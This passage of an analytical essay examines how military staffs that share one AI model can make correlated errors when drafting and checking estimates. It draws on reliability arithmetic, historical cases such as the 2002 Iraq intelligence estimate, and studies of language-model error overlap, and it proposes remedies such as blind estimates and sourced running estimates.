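Sections can depend on a model even if their officers never use it themselves. If six officers receive the same machine draft, it primes all six to accept the same figures. A draft written by a person can prime its readers too, but when each section writes its own estimate, the sections at least start from different drafts.

A section short of time may also ask a model to check a draft. If the same model wrote it, the model may well repeat its mistake. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026), a mathematical paper on chains of AI checkers, points out that a checker can be excellent at finding random errors and still poor at finding errors made by a model from its own family. If an order contains an ambiguous sentence, six sections that paste it into the same model will probably get the same reading, and they may then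 count this as six officers agreeing.

Using different models does not help if they all read the same wrong document. An AI tool usually looks up files and records before it answers, so if a road table is out of date, Gemini and ChatGPT will both repeat its errors. Staffs are sharing more of their data. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analyzing data. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports that his office is also finding uses for Maven in logistics, supply and readiness.

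Merging these systems would save officers the hours they waste finding out why two databases disagree, and it would give the Fort Polk captains the single source of truth they asked for. It would also remove a warning, because a disagreement between two databases is sometimes the first sign that one of them is wrong.

The worst case is a model that drafts the estimate and also updates the running estimates. The G-3 is supposed to catch a wrong figure in the draft by comparing it with the section's own running estimate. If the same model wrote both from the same data, the two will match, and an officer who follows the procedure correctly will still pass the error. In the mission analysis experiment, a single agent wrote the running estimates for every function.

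Removing one of these dependencies can leave the others in place. For example, giving the logistics section a different model may produce a different reading of an ambiguous order, but it won't correct a road table or running estimate that already contains the error.

### One wrong march time

Suppose the draft for the river crossing contains a march time that is 45 minutes too short, an error like those at Fort Polk.

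The lead brigade has to drive 100 km to the river. The model takes a planned speed of 20 km an hour from the division's road table and calculates a five-hour march, so the plan has the brigade leaving at 0400 and arriving at 0900. But shelling has damaged the last 15 km of the road, and heavy vehicles can now manage only 10 km an hour there. That stretch will take 90 minutes instead of 45, so the brigade will arrive at 0945. Nobody has updated the road table, and all the sections use it through the same AI tool, which also maintains their running estimates.

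| Who handles the claim | What they do | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (G-2) | Works out that the enemy reserve can reach the far bank at 0930 | The brigade is half an hour ahead |
| Operations (G-3) | Compares the march time with the running estimate, then has the tool repeat the calculation | Both give five hours |
| Logistics (G-4) | Calculates the fuel for a five-hour march | The brigade has enough |
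| Wargame players | Put the brigade at the river at 0900 and the enemy reserve there at 0930 | The crossing starts before the enemy arrives |

All of these officers did their jobs. The G-2 is right about the enemy, the G-3's arithmetic is right, and the wargame is consistent with the estimates. The commander sees three sections and a wargame in agreement, but the enemy reserve will reach the river 15 minutes before the brigade does. All four results depend on a speed nobody has checked.

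Another model would read the same table and give the same answer, and an officer who repeated the division would also get five hours. To stop the error, the staff needs a fact from outside the table, such as how long a vehicle recently took to drive that road. The logistics section (G-4) may already have it. If a supply convoy used the route last night, its log will show that the last 15 km took an hour and a half. But the claim sent to that section was about fuel, so nobody there had a reason to open the log.

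A running estimate that the G-3 kept separately, using reports from units on the road, would also have worked. It would have shown five hours and 45 minutes where the draft had five hours, and someone would have had to explain the difference.

A red team could help even if it knew nothing about the shelling. It could ask what happens if the march takes longer than planned, and it would find that a delay of just 30 minutes lets the enemy get there first. That would give the staff a reason to send someone to look at the road.

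### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate how much protection a shared cause takes away. Karl Fleming proposed it in 1975 for backup equipment in nuclear power plants, and engineers call it the beta-factor model. It divides each component's failures into those that happen to it alone and those whose cause disables all the components together. The same method works for several people who check the same claim, using these symbols:

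- m: each checker's miss rate
- β (beta): the share of each checker's misses that come from the shared cause
- n: the number of checkers who check the same claim
- q: the probability that a checker misses a wrong claim when the shared cause is absent
- P: the probability that all n checkers miss a wrong claim

Suppose three checkers review the same 1,000 wrong claims, and each checker misses 200 of them, a miss rate of 0.2. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss a given claim is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so 8 of the 1,000 errors get through.

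Now suppose that 30% of each checker's misses have a shared cause. That is 60 claims, and all three checkers miss the same 60. Each also misses 140 of the other 940 claims for reasons of their own, so q is 140/940, or about 0.149. The chance that all three miss one of these is 0.149 cubed, or about 0.0033, which adds roughly three claims. In total about 63 errors get through, or 6.3%. In symbols:

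P = βm + (1 − βm)qⁿ, where q = (1 − β)m / (1 − βm)

As the number of checkers grows, qⁿ shrinks toward zero and P approaches βm, which is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Adding more checkers with the same shared cause therefore cannot bring P below 6%. Engineers often use a shorter formula, βm + ((1 − β)m)ⁿ, which also gives 6.3% here.

The formula assumes that all checkers have the same miss rate, that the shared cause makes either all of them miss an error or none of them, and that their other misses are independent. It also assumes that one objection gets an error corrected, which may be optimistic if a captain objects and a colonel disagrees. The 30% is only an example, since nobody has measured this share for a military staff.

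Han replaces the clean split with a gradual one. In this model every error has its own probability of fooling a checker: an obvious error might fool one in 20, and a subtle one nine in ten. The errors that survive the early checks are mostly the subtle ones, so each additional check removes a smaller share of what is left. The last column below applies Han's formula to checkers with the same 20% miss rate, and sets two checkers to miss the same error as often as they do in the beta-factor model. (It uses a beta distribution for the difficulty of errors, which is a standard choice and has nothing to do with the β above.)

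| Checkers | All miss it: independent | All miss it: shared cause | All miss it: some errors harder than others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 6.0% | 0.4% |

The 6% floor therefore depends on whether there are errors that nobody in the group can catch. If some errors are only hard to catch, adding checkers keeps helping, though far less than it would if the checkers were independent. Han proves that the floor returns once the model includes any errors that always get through. The march time is such an error for anyone who relies on the road table, while a misread sentence in an order may only be hard to catch. A real staff probably faces both kinds, and it can't tell which it has from two checkers alone, because the last two columns are the same up to that point.

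Suppose 12 claims in the 120-claim draft used earlier are wrong. Three independent checks of every claim would let through about one error in every ten such drafts. With the 30% shared cause, the three checks would let through seven or eight errors in every ten drafts.

This analysis applies when more than one section checks the same claim. If each claim goes only to the section that owns it, n is 1 and P equals m, whatever β is. Sharing a model then does harm by making that single checker miss more errors. Suppose the owners' miss rate rises from 20% to 30% because their running estimates now match the draft too often. On average, 3.6 of the 12 errors would get through instead of 2.4.

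Sharing a model can also concentrate errors in one plan. If six sections using different tools each misread one order in six, the misreadings will mostly fall in different plans. If they all use the same model, one plan may contain all six misreadings and the next five none. The average number of errors per plan is the same, but one commander gets a badly wrong plan whose parts agree with one another.

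### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

People can produce matching errors without sharing a tool. In the 1980s some software engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote on the answer. The calculations behind this idea often assumed that the programs would fail independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs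 with a reference program's.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 inputs with more than one failure, a tenth of the actual number.

Some of the students had made the same logical mistake in the same awkward part of the problem. Others had made different mistakes that happened to show up on the same unusual inputs. Staff sections could likewise fail together on a badly worded order, even if each used a different model or none.

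Supporters of the method, including Algirdas Avižienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the students' development process was not strict enough. They argued that better testing and firmer rules for keeping the teams apart would have eliminated many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that multiple versions were useless. Voting among three of the programs did reduce failures on average, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. A stricter process might narrow that gap, but engineers would still have to measure it before relying on a calculation that assumes independence.

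### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a joint assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons program.

The agreement between agencies had looked like strong support, but much of it depended on the same few sources. A presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman reported in 2005 that virtually all the intelligence on Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence questioned him and passed on his claims, which led to about a hundred American reports. An analyst who counted those reports would have seen plenty of evidence, though they rested almost entirely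 on the word of one man whom the American agencies had hardly met.

The agencies also based some assessments on earlier ones without carrying forward the doubts attached to them, which the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report calls "layering." Analysts treated a certain type of tanker truck as a sign that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, then treated the apparent movements as evidence of renewed production. If the trucks were doing something else, both conclusions lost their support. A staff can do the same if a model changes "the reserve is probably still in the north" to "the reserve is in the north" in a running estimate, and the next draft uses that line as a fact.

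Some agencies did disagree. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, and most agencies thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's centrifuge experts, judged that they probably weren't. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with Energy about the tubes and also doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The dissenters were right, but the estimate's main text adopted the majority view. The majority relied partly on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which had wrongly advised that the tubes were unlikely to be for rockets. Other agencies deferred to the Center because it specialized in conventional weapons, including rockets, much as the rest of a staff would defer to the G-3 on a march time.

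The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in 2006 that the official inquiries expected too much from better methods. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and deceived inspectors in the 1990s, so it was reasonable to suspect him of hiding more. Jervis argued that sounder analysis would probably have made the agencies less certain rather than led them to the opposite conclusion. Similarly, a division staff that traces its agreement to a single road table might only become less certain, but an officer who sees "five hours, unconfirmed" has a reason to ask who last drove the road.

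## How often language models and their users make the same errors

Researchers have measured how often language models make the same errors on tasks such as exam questions, legal questions, forecasts and rough numerical guesses. None of the tasks was a staff estimate, and several of the papers are preprints, which haven't been peer reviewed.

### Nine models, about two checks

In the main test in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence in each pair supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "One battalion holds the far bank" contradicts "Nobody is defending the crossing." The task resembles checking a claim in a draft against a report. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their majority.

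Kohli then calculated how strongly the models' errors were correlated. A correlation of 0 means that two models are wrong on the same items only as often as chance would produce, and 1 means that they are always wrong on the same items. The average was 0.391. The effective number of independent checks, which is how many fully independent checks would carry the same information, follows from a formula that uses the number of models, k, and their average correlation, r:

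effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the nine models, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The formula comes from survey research, where interviewing nine members of one household yields less information than interviewing nine strangers. If k errors are equally large on average and correlate at r, the variance of their average is (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k times that of a single error, compared with 1/n times for n independent errors. Setting the two equal gives n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r). As k grows, n approaches 1/r, here about 2.6, so even a hundred models like these would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

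A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. On two other datasets, also with 1,000 items each, the vote did worse than the best model (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). In the main test, all nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item on average.

Every model is more likely to fail on hard items, but an item's difficulty for people explains little of the overlap in errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items that people had found about equally difficult, the correlation fell to 0.06. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because the answer counted as right was simply the one most people chose. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent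 to only 2.67 independent checks.

People look much more independent in the same comparison, with effective numbers of 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 on the three datasets. However, these people are simulated. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from everyone's pooled answers, so a simulated person can't have consistent habits, such as misreading the same kind of sentence every time. Comparing ten people with nine models also slightly favors the people. By the formula, nine people would score about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9. Officers who went through the same school and read the same doctrine may be less independent than these figures suggest.

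A staff could investigate the claims on which models disagree instead of taking a majority vote. In Kohli's main test, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers were wrong. They disagreed on the other 681, and the majority was wrong on 251 of them. Investigating every disagreement would have covered 251 of the majority's 280 errors, but officers would have had to examine 68% of the pairs.

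### Questions that every model misses

If a single objection is enough to stop an error, the error gets through only when every checker is wrong. The share of cases in which this happens is the co-failure rate. Chen (2026) measured it in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* for 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the strongest models of mid-2026. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Any method that picks one of the models' answers, such as a vote, will also get those questions wrong.

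The average correlation doesn't reveal this rate. Suppose two groups of three models each answer 100 questions:

| Who is wrong | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 64 questions | 56 questions |
| Exactly one model | 12 | 36 |
| Exactly two models | 24 | 0 |
| All three models | 0 | 8 |

In both groups, each model is wrong on 20 questions and each pair is wrong together on eight, so the correlation is 0.25 and the formula gives an effective number of 2.0. But in group A at least one model is right on every question, while in group B all three fail on eight questions. A staff that investigates every objection would therefore do better with group A, while one that takes a majority vote would do better with group B, where the vote is wrong on eight questions instead of 24.

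Chen used a standard statistical model to predict, from the correlations between pairs of language models, the share of mathematics questions that all the models would miss. The prediction was 2.1%, less than half the actual rate. The gap is zero for two language models and grows as more are added. A staff that uses two can therefore estimate from their correlation how often both will fail, but a staff that uses ten would have to count the questions that all ten miss.

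The form of the question also makes a big difference. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models tested got wrong. When the models answered 79 of these questions without seeing any options, they all missed the same ten, or 12.7%. The uncertainty is again wide, from 6.2% to 22.0%, and a panel of language models did the grading, which could introduce shared errors of its own. Luck probably explains much of the difference, because at least one of dozens of models is likely to guess correctly from a short list of options. A staff estimate has no such list, so the free-response figure is the better guide.

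Luck also matters in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The researchers take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers, but at least one of 15 people guessing independently among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

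A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A staff that asked several models about a legal limit on a strike could therefore get the same wrong answer from each. The models had no internet access, so a tool that looks up the law might do better. But one of the five questions that every model got wrong was about an official resolution that the prompt didn't include. Staff sections whose tools all lack the same annex would have the same problem.

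### Why better models may overlap more

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer. They counted only questions that both models got wrong, so that stronger models would not seem to share fewer errors simply because they make fewer. Across 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Coming from the same company raised agreement by about two percentage points in the smaller set and seven in the larger one.

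Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces. Manrique and colleagues also found that models grouped by ability more than by company. For example, Claude Opus answered more like Google's Gemini than like Claude Sonnet.

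Two stronger models can let fewer wrong claims through than two weaker ones even if their misses are more correlated, so the trend is not a reason for a staff to choose weaker models. Suppose two old models each miss 20% of wrong claims, and their misses correlate at 0.4. About 10% of wrong claims would get past both. If two newer models each miss 5% and their misses correlate at 0.6, only about 3% would get past both. The second model does add less in the newer pair, where it catches 38% of the wrong claims the first one missed, compared with 48% in the old pair.

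### Asking the same model again

An officer who doubts a figure may ask the model to estimate it again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested how much this helps with Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up, such as a town's daily water use. Answering them is probably the closest task in these studies to estimating a march time or an enemy's fuel stocks. Fifteen models answered 529 such questions, hundreds of times each.

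Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906. By the formula, 30 answers from one model were equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers typically reduced the error by 1.7%, because the model's answers to a question usually missed in the same direction. If the model had been equally likely to guess too high or too low on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74–79%. All 15 models tended to guess too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, though this pattern explains only part of the shared error.

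When several copies of a model discussed their answers for three rounds, the spread between their answers shrank by 93%, but their shared error barely changed. A model that revised its answer alone improved about as much as one that took part in a discussion. An officer who saw only the final answers might mistake their close agreement for accuracy. The models were fairly small, and a single answer was within the right order of magnitude on only 12–34% of the questions, so larger models might behave differently.

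Models can also miss errors in their own work that they catch elsewhere. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui of 14 open models, in which an average of 64.5% of a model's own errors remained after its self-check, though the models caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. This suggests that pasting a draft into a new conversation may work better than asking "Are you sure?" in the old one, but it won't help if the model lacks the fact it needs.

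A review can also damage correct work. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) separately counts the wrong answers that a revision corrects and the right answers that it spoils. With one pair of models on mathematical tasks, revision lowered overall accuracy, but it raised accuracy when the models swapped roles. Suppose a model reviews the invented draft of 120 claims, 12 of them wrong, and corrects six of the wrong claims but spoils 5% of the 108 right ones. The draft would still contain 11 or 12 errors, including five or six introduced by the review.

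A staff may sometimes ask a model to grade a draft rather than revise it. Kim and colleagues tested this kind of grading by using one model's answers as the key for scoring other models. The judging model marks a wrong answer as right whenever it makes the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One of Alibaba's large Qwen models judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Meta model 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Meta model 51%. If a staff had a draft graded by the model that wrote it, or by a closely related one, the grade would probably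 be too high.

### What a second company's model adds

If asking again adds so little, a staff could turn to a model from another company. The highest overlap between companies comes from Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, who asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events. Their errors correlated at 0.77. Part of this comes from the events themselves, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The other studies found lower correlations. The last column below applies the formula to two models at each study's average:

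| Source and task | Who gives the two answers | Correlation | Effective number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, rough estimates | The same model twice | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, rough estimates | Different models | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| Chen, mixed exam questions | Same company | 0.53 | 1.31 |
| Chen, mixed exam questions | Different companies | 0.46 | 1.37 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | Same company | 0.44 | 1.39 |
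| Kohli, sentence pairs | Different companies | 0.39 | 1.44 |
| Spiro, forecasts | Different companies | 0.77 | 1.13 |

Chen's correlations come from a smaller pool of 15 models, and Kohli had only two pairs from the same company.

Suppose each model misses 20% of wrong claims. The probability that two models both miss the same one is m² + r × m × (1 − m), where m is the miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses. On average, one model would miss 2.4 of the 12 errors in the invented draft. Two models from the same company would both miss about 1.3 at Kohli's correlation, and two from different companies about 1.2. Two independent checkers would both miss 0.5. Chen measured a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, at which two checks by the same model would both miss 2.0.

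On these figures, adding a second model roughly halves the number of errors that get through. Which models are paired matters more than who made the second one, which makes little difference on average. Kohli's correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, equivalent to between 0.8 and 1.6 of the 12 errors getting through. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar of all.

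These figures are rough because they use wrong answers to test questions as a proxy for missed errors in a draft. The 30% shared cause assumed earlier also seems too low, since it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26, which is below every average in the table.

The evidence for mixing models is better when they are similarly accurate. Chen compared groups of three different models that met this condition with three answers from the best single model. On a hard multiple-choice test, the mixed groups scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average, and they did better however Chen divided the data. On the mathematics questions, their advantage was two points and could have been chance. When Chen tried every trio from the 15 models, regardless of accuracy, the majority vote on the hard test was on average ten points worse than the trio's best member. A weak model with an equal vote can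 therefore lower a group's accuracy, although its objections may still be worth investigating.

Comparing a group with its best model is also a little unfair, since someone has to grade the answers to find out which model is best. A staff that picks a model without testing it may get an average one. In Kohli's main test, the average model was right on 67.5% of the pairs, and the vote beat it by 4.5 percentage points.

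Errors may overlap less in longer writing. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) looked at four models' translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. At least one model made a major error in 150 passages, but the review found no passage where all four did. A second translation would often have helped a reader notice the mistake. However, the review covered only the 278 of those passages' 600 translations that an automatic measure had flagged as unusual, so the other 322 may contain errors too.

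### Several people with the same adviser

All these measurements compare models with one another. Officers who consult the same model could also come to make more similar errors, but only if they follow its advice. Spiro looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the group's forecasts from before and after the launch with what language models would have predicted.

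The group's forecasts moved toward the models' predictions, but they also moved toward what actually happened, as forecasts should when news comes in. Once Spiro accounted for this, the remaining movement toward the models' predictions was small and could easily have been due to chance. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it doesn't show that the models had no influence.

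Metaculus is also an unlikely place to find such an effect. Its forecasters were much more accurate than the models, and nobody recorded which forecasters had consulted a model. If only a few did and copied its answer, the median forecast would hardly move. Officers may rely on a model more, especially outside their own field, as the students at the Marine Corps college did. In the flight simulator experiment described earlier, two people sharing one automated aid followed its wrong instructions about as often as one person did.

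Spiro also compared errors by topic. Before ChatGPT, people overestimated the chance of an event on much the same topics as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro attributes this to the models learning human biases from their training text. The comparison covers only five topics, so it is weak evidence. But if the explanation is right, an officer who never opens the tool may still make the same mistake as the model, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

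## Making checks independent and measuring whether they are

A staff can make its checks more independent, though never completely so, by changing what officers see before they check a draft, which model they use, and where their facts come from. Each change removes a different kind of dependence, and some require far more resources than others.

### Recording a figure before opening the draft

The easiest remedy is a blind estimate, a figure or judgment that a checker records before seeing the machine's draft. An officer in the G-3 section works out the march time and writes it down before opening the draft for the river crossing. If the draft gives a different time, the difference is on record and somebody has to explain it. This keeps the draft from priming the officer, but an officer who takes the speed from the outdated road table will still get five hours.

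*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this order of work with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees read about classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then change their answers, while another saw the recommendation first. Half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading.

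With misleading advice, trainees who judged first got 53.5% of the items right, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. They also copied the bad advice in full less often (25.8% against 46.8%). With good advice, those who judged first scored 65.2% and the others 66.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Useful tools are wrong much less than half the time, so the overall benefit would be smaller in practice. If both differences are accurate, judging first raises accuracy once more than about 6% of the advice is wrong.

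The effect was smaller among professionals. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from an AI tool. Eight had to record provisional answers before seeing the tool's. When the tool was wrong about the more clear-cut findings, these eight were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the other eleven. When it was right, the eight did slightly worse (94% against 96%). Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image.

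The radiologists who judged first revised only about 5% of the answers that differed from the tool's, although the tool was more accurate than they were. A staff section that has committed itself to a march time may similarly defend it against a correct draft. The chief of staff could therefore require the section to check source reports whenever the two figures differ by more than a set threshold, such as 20 minutes.

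The model shouldn't see the section's figure either. In a trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 physicians diagnosed written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Some physicians pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the model had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model hadn't seen any answers, its list included all three of another physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. If an officer types "I get 5:45, do you agree?", the model's agreement may be very weak evidence that the figure is right.

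In that trial, physicians scored 82% when they judged first and 85% when the AI went first, which was not a significant difference. Judging first took 57 seconds (9%) longer per case, which may also have been chance. The extra time grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes software that hides the model's output until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the evidence for it and their confidence in it. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on the model or makes people cling to their first answer. A staff would probably need a similar restriction, because officers who are short of time will be tempted to skip making their own estimate before seeing the AI's. They may also need that step most when short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a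 study of AI advice in pathology, time pressure appeared to increase the weight that participants gave to the AI's estimates.

### A different model or a different source

Giving the checker a different model from the one that wrote the draft reduces dependence on one model's tendencies, and this is easy when a portal already offers several. But the tests described earlier suggest that a second model only halves the number of errors that get through.

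A staff can find out in advance how much a second model could add by grading all the models on one set of questions with known answers, as Chen does. The largest possible gain is the share of questions the best model gets wrong minus the share every model gets wrong. In a pool of 15 models, the best one missed 7.7% of a mixed set of exam questions and all 15 missed 3.3%. Choosing a correct answer whenever at least one model gave it would therefore have gained 4.4 percentage points. On a harder test, the possible gain was 12 points.

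Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing which model to trust on each question in the mixed set, and none was clearly better than always using the best model. In a staff, a person would have to settle the disagreements, which takes time. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial by Dembrower and colleagues in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each scan. The AI and one radiologist detected about as many cancers as two radiologists, with half the human readings, but 38% more cases needed arbitration.

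If the road table is wrong, the staff needs a different source. An officer can call the battalion nearest the road, read the log of last night's convoy, or ask for a drone flight or patrol. A conventional calculation on paper or in a spreadsheet is only partly independent, because it avoids the model's arithmetic but may still use the same table. A phone call takes a few minutes, while a patrol takes hours and may put soldiers in danger. These checks also add work for subordinate units. If six sections each send five questions to a battalion preparing to attack, it has 30 questions to answer.

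*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes what can happen without a second source of information. In 2003, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. A Defense Science Board task force later found that when the system's assumptions stopped holding, the operators had no way to question the sensor data. An officer whose only information about the road comes from the staff's AI tool has the same problem, although the Patriot is not a language model.

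A new source also has to be independent of the original one. The battalion may take its answer from the same road table, so the officer should ask who last drove the road and when.

### A cell that works without the model

A staff can also have a few officers work without the model. They read the order and source reports themselves and answer the main questions, such as how long the march will take and where the enemy's reserve will go. This keeps the model out of the reading, drafting and checking, as long as the officers don't take facts from running estimates the model wrote.

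A cell that repeated the whole mission analysis would use up the time saved by machine drafting, but three officers spending three hours on the main questions would use only nine officer-hours. In a Modern War Institute article about Fort Polk, three captains expect connections to fail in combat and tell staffs to rehearse planning without their AI tools. Officers who took turns in the cell would also get some of that practice during ordinary planning.

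The cell may be wrong more often than the model. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians without AI scored 75%, while the model alone scored nearly 90%. So when the cell disagrees with the draft, the staff should go back to the evidence before deciding which to believe. The staff may find this hard. In an experiment with 428 people, reported in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), participants who also saw another person's judgment relied less on the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong.

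### Running estimates with a recorded origin

A staff can let the model read the running estimates but allow only people and sensor feeds to change them, so that the same model doesn't write both the draft and the estimates used to check it. Each entry should also include its source. The entry for the damaged road might read: "Last 15 km, 10 km an hour. Supply convoy log, 0210 today. Entered by the G-4 night clerk." An officer can then see that the figure is recent and came from someone who drove the road.

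Recording an entry's date matters as much as recording its source, because the date shows an officer which information is old enough to need another look. Kane and Chaudhry discuss an American strike on an Iranian school that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. They write that the evidence so far points to broader failures, including outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, rather than a discrete AI error.

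If six sections each make 60 entries a day and spend a minute on the origin of each entry, that work would take six officer-hours a day. People can't enter everything by hand, and a brigade that banned machine entries would probably leave most of its spot reports unread. As a compromise, the model could propose entries in a separate column, marked as machine-made, and a person could confirm those that matter to the decision.

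Sensor feeds need the same care, because software often labels what a camera sees before a person looks at it. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time in the latest public test data, from 2024, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software may have improved since, but an entry such as "three tanks, from drone" can still be based on a label the software produced. The entry should therefore include who or what identified the tanks.

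### Central testing

Headquarters that use the same model will run into many of the same errors, so it would be wasteful for each to discover them separately. A central office could test each new version of the model on staff tasks and tell sections where it fails. It might report that a model is reliable on unit designations but often wrong about march times for long columns. The sections would still depend on the same model, but they would know which claims to check without it.

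Such warnings help but don't fully protect people. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had participants classify invented tissue samples with advice from a biased AI. In the first experiment, 175 students followed bad advice less when the warning stressed that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when it stressed that the AI was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped in later experiments. But participants given both the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than those who worked alone. Unlike many staff tasks, this one was easy without help.

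The U.S. Department of Defense has little capacity for such testing, according to Kane and Chaudhry. In May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the department's independent testing office, by roughly half. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The office responsible for AI governance began building clearer test procedures in spring 2026 but then lost staff to a buyout program and a return-to-office order. Congress had authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but none of them existed by August 2026, after their deadlines had passed.

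The department relies on test results from the companies that sell the models, and its strategy calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release. The companies update their models so often that a test report can go out of date in months. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund independent testing at universities and federally funded research centers. Their article is commentary, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Their account concerns testing across the whole department, so a school such as the one at Fort Leavenworth could still run its own smaller tests.

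### What independence costs

An independent check is expensive because the checker can't reuse the work behind the draft. Here are some ways to check that the march takes five hours, with invented but plausible times:

| Check | Minutes of work | What it still shares with the draft | Finds the damaged road? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the draft with a running estimate that the model maintains | 2 | The model and the road table | No |
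| Ask another company's model | 3 | The road table | No |
| Calculate by hand before reading the draft | 6 | The road table | No |
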